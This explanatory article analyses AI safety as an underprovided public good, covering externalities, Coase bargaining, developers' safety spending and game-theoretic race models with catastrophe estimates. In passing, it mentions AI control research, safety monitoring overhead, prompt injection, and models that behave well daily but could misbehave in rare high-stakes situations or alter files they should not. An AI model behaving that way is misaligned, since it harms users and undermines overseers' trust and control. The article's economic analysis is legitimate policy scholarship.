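# Market failure and public provision of AI safety

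## Public goods, externalities and the safety that AI needs

Market failure occurs when people who buy and sell in their own interest end up with too little or too much of something, judged by its value to everyone it affects. AI safety, the work of preventing accidents, misuse and other serious harm from AI systems, is a likely example. Much of this work happens inside frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies have commercial reasons to pay for some safety work, but it is less clear that they have reason to pay for enough of it, or for the right kinds, because many of the people it protects never buy anything from them.

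The gap matters most for three dangers: catastrophic accidents and misuse, authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent, and the decay of the reliable information that everyone draws on. Public provision means that governments fund or require the safety that companies leave out. Governments can also make matters worse, so a gap in the market does not by itself justify public spending. The underlying economics is much older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes Adam Smith's 1776 argument that some public works benefit a whole society but could never repay the individual who built them.

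### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

Economists usually define a public good as one that is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier cannot easily shut out people who do not pay. National defence meets both conditions, and a bag of rice meets neither. A film in a half-empty cinema is non-rival but excludable, since the staff can turn away anyone without a ticket. Ocean fish are non-excludable but rival, because anyone with a boat can go after them but each catch leaves fewer for the next boat. The definition does not depend on who produces the good. A government railway that sells tickets is not a public good, because it can exclude people who do not pay, but a fireworks display that a private club pays for is one if the whole town can watch.

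The economist Paul Samuelson formalised the first test in 1954. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's theory, the textbook pairing of the two tests comes from Richard Musgrave. Critics soon pointed out that roads and hospitals fit Samuelson's definition badly, and he conceded that most of what governments do is a blend of public and private goods. Technology can also change which category a good belongs to. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up a radio broadcast for free, but broadcasters can now restrict it to subscribers.

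An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Factory smoke is the standard example of a cost, while a beekeeper whose bees pollinate the orchard next door provides a benefit. When an AI system injures someone who is neither its seller nor its customer, this third-party harm is an externality unless some rule makes the seller pay for it.

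Free-riding is enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a radio station that costs 150 to set up and two people who each value it at 100. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. But if one pays the whole 150, the payer loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each therefore waits for the other to pay, and the station doesn't get built.

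In experiments, people free-ride less than pure self-interest would predict. In the standard version, players put money into a common pot, and the experimenter doubles it and shares it out equally. If ten players start with €10 each and all give everything, each leaves with €20, but someone who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Purely self-interested players would therefore contribute nothing, yet contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of the best possible total. They fall as the game repeats, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. It is hard to say whether these results carry over from students with a few euros to companies with billions at stake, but they suggest that free-riding reduces voluntary provision without eliminating it.

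### Samuelson's condition

How much of a public good is worth having? With bread, each buyer compares the price of another loaf with what that loaf is worth to the buyer alone. With a public good everyone consumes the same unit at once, so the benefits add up. Samuelson's condition is to provide the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals its marginal cost:

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

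G is the amount of the good, MB₁(G) is what the first of n people would pay for a little more of it, and MC(G) is the cost of that extra amount. While the left side is larger, another unit benefits people by more than it costs them. *Should the Samuelson Rule Be Modified to Account for the Marginal Cost* (Usher 2006) gives a simpler rule for an all-or-nothing project, which should go ahead if the sum of everyone's benefits exceeds the cost.

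Suppose, using invented figures, that a new safety method costs $100 million and reduces by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. Society's expected gain is $100 trillion divided by 100,000, or $1 billion, which is ten times the cost. A developer that would lose $1 trillion in the catastrophe, such as its entire market value, has an expected gain of only $10 million, so it does not buy the method. Three such developers pooling their money would have a combined expected gain of $30 million, so they would not buy it either.

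Even if the three developers cooperated perfectly, they could still leave the method unused, because 97% of the benefit goes to other people. Free-riding on one another is not what stops them, but it would become the obstacle if there were fifteen developers of that size. Together they would gain $150 million, enough to cover the cost, and each would prefer that the other fourteen paid. If a large country's citizens held a quarter of the $100 trillion, the country would gain $250 million and could sensibly pay the whole cost whatever anyone else did. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that states may sometimes be in this position, which the economist Mancur Olson called that of a "privileged group".

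The marginal version of the rule is useful because safety usually comes in larger or smaller amounts. Suppose each further $100 million buys half the risk reduction of the last. Society's gains from successive rounds are then $1 billion, $500 million, $250 million, $125 million and $62.5 million. Society should fund the first four rounds, because the fifth is worth less than the $100 million it costs, but the developers would fund none of them.

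Governments face a further cost, because the taxes that pay for the method also discourage work and encourage avoidance. If raising a dollar costs the public $1.30 (another invented figure), each round must yield $130 million, so the fourth no longer qualifies but the first still does. Economists disagree about this correction, and Usher shows that it can instead lower the required yield when a project, such as a better road, enlarges the tax base.

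Worse, nobody can observe the benefits on the left side of the equation. People whose tax bill depends on their answer have a reason to understate what safety is worth to them. Samuelson saw this, and according to Hammond, he could define the optimum but had no workable way to find it. For an unprecedented catastrophe, the 1 in 100,000 figure would also be a guess.

### Coase's reply, and where it stops

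*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) argues that the people affected by an externality can often strike a bargain, where many economists had seen grounds for a tax or a ban. In its main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's fields, and a third steer would destroy a further $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the third steer costs the rancher an extra $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for the rancher to keep only two, and a rancher who keeps the third anyway gives up that payment. Either way, the rancher keeps the third steer only if the additional meat is worth more than the additional cost, including the crop damage, so the law affects who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

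Coase also insisted that the harm runs in both directions, since protecting the farmer hurts the rancher. Much the same applies to AI. Holding back a model to protect bystanders hurts the people it would have helped, and their loss should be included in the calculation.

Coase's result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, and he was explicit that it does have costs. The parties have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He accepted that government regulation may well do better where smoke affects a vast number of people. Bargaining over the $100 million safety method would require the same steps among 8 billion people. An equal share of its cost is 1.25 cents, and an equal share of its $1 billion benefit is 12.5 cents, which is too little for anyone to negotiate over. Even if a broker offered to collect the money, some people would free-ride,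 since one person's refusal makes no difference to whether the method goes ahead.

Many of those with the most to lose are also not yet alive. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh points out that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. How much this adds to the problem depends on a moral premise, because on some views failing to bring a person into existence does not wrong that person. Even on those views, extinction is terrible for everyone now living, and the 12.5 cents is still too little to negotiate over.

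A contract to reduce the risk would also be hard to enforce. If a developer promised to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had done so, because in almost every year the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. If it did happen, there might be no court to hear the claim and no company able to pay. A deal with today's developers also would not bind a company founded next year, which might even enter the business to be paid for leaving it. Coase had noticed a mild form of this in the rancher who enlarges the herd to extract a bigger payment, and regarded it as manoeuvring before an agreement. With billions of payers and new entrants always possible, there may never be a final agreement.

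### Market failure in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts market failure as one of four kinds of obstacle to managing AI risk. The others are gaps in the science, information that developers hold and outsiders lack, and institutions that move slowly or fail to coordinate. The report is the nearest thing to an official assessment. Over 100 experts contributed to this review of the evidence, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

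Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source", and many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties. Their example is intimate imagery made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the developer does not pay for. Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and governments may reason in the same way about other countries. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over the long term. Liability law could in principle make companies pay for the harm. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether it will, since harms are hard to trace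 to a particular design choice and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

The language is cautious (market dynamics "may" create a mismatch), as expected in a document that makes no policy recommendations, and the passage doesn't estimate the size of the shortfall. It does separate bad incentives from ignorance, because the incentives would persist even if the evidence were in. The imagery case is also comparatively easy, because the victim is alive, can often prove the injury and may be able to sue, which one can't count on after a catastrophe.

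### Which kinds of safety a company can sell

"AI safety" covers several goods, and they do very differently on the two tests.

| Good | Non-rival? | Can the supplier shut out non-payers? | What a company can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Yes | For a while, by secrecy or patent | Methods that make its own product more dependable |
| Trustworthy testing | Yes, once the result exists | Yes for a private report, no for a published one | Reports and certificates |
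| A safe pace of development | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Defences against misuse | Mostly | Sometimes | Security products, doses of vaccine |
| Freedom from permanent domination | Yes | No | Almost nothing |
| Reliable shared information | Yes | Partly, by paywall | Subscriptions and licences |

A safe pace of AI development is close to a pure public good. If developers go slowly enough to test what they build, everyone is safer, including people who object to the delay. Someone who would accept more risk in exchange for earlier medical advances cannot opt out, just as a pacifist cannot opt out of national defence. One company's restraint adds little safety if the others don't slow down.

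Freedom from permanent domination is similar. Blomquist and colleagues include human agency among the candidates for a global public good, since nobody can be excluded from the benefits of a world that protects it. But domination, unlike dirty air, is worth a great deal to whoever would hold the power, so someone may be willing to pay to have this freedom taken away.

Safety research is a more mixed case. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, the computing power, money and skilled people that go into it are ordinary rival goods, and only the resulting knowledge looks public. They expect advances in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to influence practice across the field even if patents or secrecy delay them. The value that reaches others in this way, including rivals, is a spillover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that spillovers and high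 upfront costs together probably leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. It leaves open how much of the research that AI needs is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements. The split matters because a company can more easily tie small improvements to a product, though even then it may not collect their full value. In Tsoy's model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider can underinvest because the firms that build on its system do not fully compensate it.

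Some safety research also makes models more capable. This gives companies a private incentive to fund it, but it also gives governments a reason to keep the results from rival states.

Whether the other goods are public depends on which part of them one considers. A company that buys network security mainly protects itself, whereas a filter that stops a model from helping an attacker protects strangers. A test report is a private service if one client keeps it confidential, but it informs everybody if it is published. A paywall can exclude readers from news, but each exclusion is a small waste because serving one more reader costs almost nothing. A newspaper also cannot charge people for the benefit of living among well-informed neighbours.

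A provider can sometimes get paid for a good without excluding anyone from it, by charging for something connected to it. British lighthouses were often funded by dues that shipowners paid at the ports, although John Stuart Mill thought in 1848 that nobody would build lighthouses for profit, since a passing ship cannot be made to pay a toll. A developer does much the same when it builds safety into a product and charges for the product. Competitors can exploit this arrangement, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. If a shopping centre provides free parking, a competitor can open next door without any, let its customers use the first centre's spaces, and undercut it on price.

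## Safety that customers pay for

Charging for safety as part of a product works best when the buyer is also the person at risk. Economists who study liability therefore separate two kinds of accident. A product accident hurts the customer, for example when an AI system gives false answers, leaks the customer's data or fails at a task. A non-product accident hurts a third party. According to the literature that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews, market pressure does much to prevent product accidents but much less to prevent non-product accidents.

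### Why competition rewards protecting the buyer

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $100 a month to a business when it works, and a serious failure costs the business $1,000. If the assistant fails in 3% of months, the expected loss is $30 a month, so the business will pay at most $70. A rival assistant that fails in only 1% of months is worth $90, so its developer can charge up to $20 more, or charge the same and take the customer. If the $1,000 loss instead falls on a stranger, both assistants are worth $100 to the business, and the developer that paid for the lower failure rate earns nothing from it.

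Hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, are an example of the first case. They probably slow the use of AI in high-stakes work such as core banking, so a developer that eliminated them would win a lot of business.

This assumes that buyers can tell the two assistants apart. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that companies would invest the right amount in product safety if everyone knew the risks exactly, but they doubt that customers can judge a complex machine learning system. Anyone can look up hallucination rates on a public leaderboard, but a business that deploys an AI agent throughout its operations will struggle to foresee what might go wrong, so the market can provide too little safety even when it is the customers who benefit.

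Many accidents hurt both customers and strangers. Askell and her co-authors give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of over 8,000 vehicles for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the people in the car. Drivers who pay for good brakes also protect pedestrians. Similarly, customers who pay for an agent that doesn't alter files it shouldn't also protect other people's files. But when a filter stops a customer from using a model for a cyberattack, honest customers benefit little, and the filter occasionally refuses their legitimate requests.

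The law can also make harm to third parties a problem for the customer. For example, an author whose work a model reproduces may be able to sue the business that used the output. Businesses want protection from such claims, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend customers or cover their legal costs. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would hurt have no comparable claim.

### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

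The company that trains a model is often not the one that serves the public. Tsoy models a market in which one AI provider sells access to several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine, but the provider loses nothing directly.

The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do. Each client then bargains with it over an access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally the clients choose how much to sell. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. Client i's cost for each unit it sells is:

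cᵢ = a + b / (kᵢ + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents when nobody adds any safety data. The client's own safety data is kᵢ and the provider's is n, which counts the model's baseline safety as 1. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general-purpose data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. The exponent β sets how fast accident costs fall as safety data is added. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the total in brackets halves the avoidable cost. Tsoy takes this shape from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as its training data grows.

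Perfect training in this formula means behaviour that minimises the client's combined losses from accidents and reduced usefulness, so some accidents may still happen.

Client firms invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of the whole industry. A client with lower accident costs sells more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. The client gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not. For five clients whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β again at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that for each dollar a client gains by cutting its costs, the other four together lose 57 cents of profit. Each client aims for about 76% more safety data than the industry would choose if it acted as one company.

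Industry profit is an odd yardstick, however, because it excludes what customers gain from cheaper products. Once that gain is included, the same five clients invest slightly too little, and clients invest too much only when there are more than seven of them. The result also doesn't mean that more competition brings more safety. Going from two clients to five lowers each client's target by about 22%, because each one sells less and so saves less from any cut in cost per unit.

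The provider's safety training helps every client at once, but the provider earns money from it only through access fees. If bargaining gives it half of the gain from extra safety data, it still pays the full cost. With flat subscription fees and ρ at 0.5, it then gathers only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit, at least while clients are still adding training of their own. All the clients would be better off paying more for a safer model, but each bargains separately.

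As long as clients add to the provider's training, this shortfall doesn't make the finished product less safe, but it is wasteful because each client repeats work that the provider could have done once. The product is less safe only where the best plan was for the provider to train so thoroughly that clients had nothing to add.

Tsoy also considers several policies. A minimum safety standard never lowers investment in the model, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider could cover what the access fees do not. Moving existing liability from clients to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider passes the cost on.

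As Tsoy states, the model leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only "lower-impact errors" that follow scaling laws. This exclusion matters because a company can use data from frequent small errors to reduce them, and can tell from what they cost whether it has succeeded, but it can do neither with a catastrophe that has never happened. An injury to a stranger also affects a client's decisions only if it leads to a fine or a loss of reputation. Tsoy doesn't fit the model to data from real companies, so the model is better evidence for the direction of these incentives than for their size.

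### Research that rivals can copy

A travel agency's safety training benefits only that agency. Research is harder to keep private, and funders have to pay for it before they know whether it will work.

Suppose an exploratory project costs $60 million and would save developers one cent on each of the 10 billion tasks that customers run in a year. A single developer serving the whole market would save $100 million in a year and would fund the project. If five developers split the market equally, each would save only $20 million, but the project would still cost $60 million. One of them might still fund it if it could keep the method secret and use its lower costs to win customers. If the other four could copy the method, that advantage would disappear, and no developer would fund the project even though it would save the industry $100 million. A developer would still fund a $5 million refinement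 that saved it $20 million, even if everyone copied it later.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws roughly this division within AI safety. Companies have worked hard on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, because each improvement makes the product better. They have less reason to look for entirely new designs, such as systems that could be mathematically proven safe, because the benefits may take years to arrive and a start-up that has to show investors fast revenue growth can't easily wait.

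The evidence that companies neglect such work is suggestive but thin. OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70% wanted the field to give safety research higher priority, though this doesn't show how much companies spend on it. Some newer research areas came from non-profits and others from companies. Redwood Research, a non-profit, led the founding work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely without trusting it. METR, another non-profit, did early work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But researchers at OpenAI did much of the early work on circuits, the small groups of connected neurons that perform particular functions inside a network. So companies fund some exploratory research, and secrecy, prestige or a wish to recruit good scientists may be enough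 to justify it.

Developers can also share the cost. If five developers split the $60 million project, each pays $12 million and saves $20 million. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been working with its two main competitors for several weeks when it disclosed the partnerships in September. Such cooperation can deal with spillovers between developers, but it doesn't give them a reason to count benefits to everyone else, which made up 97% of the total in the earlier example of three developers.

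### The case that the market funds alignment

On a more optimistic view, safety and usefulness are largely the same thing. Alignment means making a model pursue the goals people intend, and a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. The commercial argument appears in a Fortune profile of Anthropic, under the heading "Safety leads to sales". In it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses hallucinations and prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads), both of which business customers have good reason to care about.

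The argument also gets stronger as AI does more. A chatbot that misunderstands a question wastes a minute, but an agent with access to a company's email and bank account can do real damage. Customers should therefore pay more for alignment as they hand over more control, and developers would fund it without government help.

Much of this is right, and it fits Tsoy's results for everyday errors. But customers can pay only for behaviour that they can observe or that someone can verify for them. A model that works well every day but would misbehave in some rare, high-stakes situation sells just as well as one that never would. Obedience also doesn't protect outsiders from a customer who intends harm.

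The disagreement is about whether the methods that make today's products dependable will also control much more capable systems. If they will, customers are already paying for most of the technical work, and the remaining gaps are mainly in addressing misuse and the pace of development. If new methods are needed, customers may not demand them until the systems that require them already exist. Many experts doubt that refining current methods will be enough, but the question remains unsettled.

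Anthropic's filing for its share sale hints at which kinds of safety the company expects investors to value. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and playing down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Companies write such filings to reassure investors and satisfy lawyers, so this is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, but it does suggest that dependable products are easier to justify to shareholders than expensive caution.

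### Companies that sell safety itself

Some companies, such as insurers, sell safety without selling a model. Start-ups including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now compete with established insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. An insurer that will have to pay for a system's failures has a reason to examine the system first, so its willingness to offer a policy is evidence about the system's safety that customers couldn't easily get themselves.

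*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little reason for governments to intervene in this market, since it has both buyers and sellers. (Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.) But investors can fund a start-up for years before it makes a profit, so the number of new companies is only modest evidence of what customers will pay. The policies so far also cover only small and medium-sized product accidents, which competition already discourages.

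Testing companies face a similar limit. A business will pay for a private report on a system it plans to buy, but if anyone can read the report, the most likely customer is the developer, so the tester has a reason to please the company it is judging.

The interpretability work that a company can sell most easily is specific to one client. For example, it can charge a hospital for finding out why a diagnostic model makes a certain mistake. A general discovery about how neural networks store information is worth far more to the world, but competitors will use it as soon as they learn of it. The company may still do general research to win clients, much as a law firm publishes articles, but it will do much less than would be best for society.

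Security has the largest natural market of the three because a bank will pay a great deal to keep intruders out of its own network. It will pay much less for safeguards on someone else's model.

These businesses can therefore sell tailored research, private test results and defences for a particular client. None has an obvious way to charge for a safe pace of development or for freedom from permanent domination. Governments can create demand where none existed, for instance by requiring a test before release, but the market's role is then only to supply the service.

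### What developers spend on safety

The best recent figures on developers' safety work measure computing power, staff or publications, not dollars. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This self-reported figure covers only one week at one company, and it may understate the safety effort because studying a finished model can take far less computing power than training a new one.

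OpenAI's best-known figure is its August estimate of the compute overhead from its new monitoring, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. That is a substantial overhead for a developer to accept, but the compute goes to watching AI systems at work, so comparing the figure with Anthropic's 6% does not show that OpenAI does three times as much safety research.

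Safety's share looks smaller when measured by headcount. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The count has no clear definition of safety work, so it may or may not include engineers who make a product more reliable. The employee total also includes sales staff, lawyers and others who do no research, so safety's share of researchers is probably higher.

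Publications are easier to count but harder to interpret. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model classify each one by its title. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the analysis had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment work. They also noted that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, which inflates safety's share of what they do publish. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of unrelated science, which lowers safety's share there. Finke himself calls the link between publication counts and actual effort dubious.

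Better numbers may be coming. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor its own figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every computing job and its purpose. They want to verify a slowdown, so they mainly need to distinguish research that increases capabilities from everything else. They expect companies to look for loopholes, and argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

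Even with an accurate log, it would be hard to decide which work counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a developer could reasonably count all of that work as safety or none of it. To show what the market leaves out, the accounts would have to separate safety work that a developer would pay for anyway from work that mainly protects people who are not its customers.

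## How competition between AI developers affects speed and safety

When a developer moves computing power from research to safety, it pays for the safety work and also gives its rivals time to get ahead. A developer without rivals would only have to pay for the work. Economists have built several models of how the risk of falling behind changes developers' behaviour. In most of them, the first company to reach advanced AI gets most of the reward, but a catastrophe would hurt every company.

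### An early model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first well-known model of an AI race in 2016. In it, several teams compete to build a transformative AI. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the most capability left after subtracting its precautions. A disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses much the same set-up for competing firms. Both models include a measure called enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

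Suppose two teams know that one of them leads by 0.2, on a scale where taking full precautions sets a team back by 1. If enmity is 1, the leader can take only 20% of full precautions, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the leader took 30%, the follower could overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just under 10%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can take 40%. The follower could still win by going just below 20%, but winning at that risk is worth no more to it than letting the leader win at 40%. A closer race is more dangerous because the leader can take fewer precautions. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.02 allows only 2% of full precautions.

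Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. But each team in their model chooses its precautions only once, so no team can respond when a rival slows down.

### Why firms may race for a prize they would rather nobody won

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how the number of competing firms affects safety. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety as it develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual work. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety reduces the chance of a catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is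 more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

They also find a critical number of firms. The expected value of reaching AGI, for the firm that does so, is positive below this number and negative above it, but firms race in both cases. As an invented example, suppose the winner gains 100 if all goes well, the losers gain nothing, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. With few firms, the chance of doom might be 40%, so winning is worth 60 − 40 = 20. With many firms, it might be 60%, so winning is worth 40 − 60 = −20. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out still faces a 60% chance of doom because its rivals carry on, so its expected payoff is −60, which is 40 worse than winning.

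As Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), firms that will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they join the race "may as well participate". This is one explanation for why executives warn about AI while investing billions in it. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a limit that binds all developers at once would relieve the pressure on each of them to compete.

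Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only two or three developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public developer also has merit in the model.

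Having fewer firms does not make development safer in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it crosses an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless, probably because each player then has a smaller chance of winning the prize but just as much to lose. Because the results depend so heavily on each model's assumptions, the theory gives a competition authority little help in deciding whether three frontier developers are safer than six.

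### Does a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies won't slow down even if the possible disaster is much worse. If the loss from doom in the example above rises from 100 to 1,000, winning is worth 40 − 600 = −560 and losing is worth −600. Winning is still better by 40, because the expected loss from doom is the same either way. Tan calls the conditions under which firms deploy AI at a negative expected value the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse. He proposes to close it by making developers liable for the harm or by making them share the prize. On his account, smaller disasters along the way would not deter developers, because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

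The cost of doom cancels out exactly only if a firm's own restraint does not change the risk. Suppose that dropping out reduces the chance of doom from 60% to 59%. Dropping out then reduces the firm's expected loss by 1% of the cost of doom, which is more than the 40 it gives up if doom would cost it more than 4,000. However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so a loss that large would matter only to managers who also count their own lives or other people's.

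Restraint matters more if rivals can see it and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays behind safety knowledge. Once that firm moves ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

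The outcome depends on the level of risk during a race. When it is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing course, and the firms can pace themselves to match the progress of safety. In between, either pattern can sustain itself. The two cutoffs are:

Lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)
Upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

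Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing. The leader ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, but that loss is enough to make racing its best choice if it expects the rival never to slow down.

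This conflicts with Tan's conclusion because Tan starts with the race under way and assumes that the opponent will accelerate, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a slowdown by one firm can lead the other to slow down. Which model is more realistic depends partly on what developers can find out about each other. In the middle range of risk, a long enough gap between building a model and deploying it undermines pacing, because a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. Outside evaluators who report on a company's internal models would shorten that gap.

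Seeing a rival's decisions doesn't always help, though. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can stop only once and for good, and each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Firms with little trust in each other race until disaster, while two rational firms with a lot of trust very probably stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can initially make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind described a similar problem in January 2026, when both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

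### Gan's model of three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race between AI developers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, which makes their AI more powerful. Their total computing power doubles every six months regardless of how they divide it.

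Gan calculates the danger at any moment by adding the danger from using a model of a given capability to the danger from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, then scaling the total down as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore gives developers more safety knowledge at each level of capability, but also exposes them to the danger at that level for longer.

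Each developer maximises the product of three things: the chance that no catastrophe happens, a discount for arriving late, and the value of the company plus its expected share of a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize by 2.5 against each rival. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

How much must one more month of delay reduce the danger before a developer accepts it? Gan calls this the hurdle, and it differs between a common rule and a race:

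Hurdle under a common rule = r
Hurdle in a race = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The discount rate, r, is 0.25% a month, and N is the number of developers. The effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, κ, is 0.075, and the prize's share of the industry's value, π, is one half. With three developers, the first term in the race is 0.75%, or three times r, because each developer bears only a third of the danger it adds and so demands three times the reduction. The second term, 7.5%, is the reward for taking the prize from two rivals. It disappears under a common rule because somebody gets the prize at any speed. A racing developer therefore accepts a month's delay only if it cuts the total danger by about 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% required under a common rule.

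| Scenario in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
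| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule is close to a ban on capability research. AI still reaches the end of the takeoff period because each developer's computing power doubles every six months, reaching almost 3,000 times its original level after 69 months. A rule that allowed only a year's delay would be easier to imagine in practice, but it would leave the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

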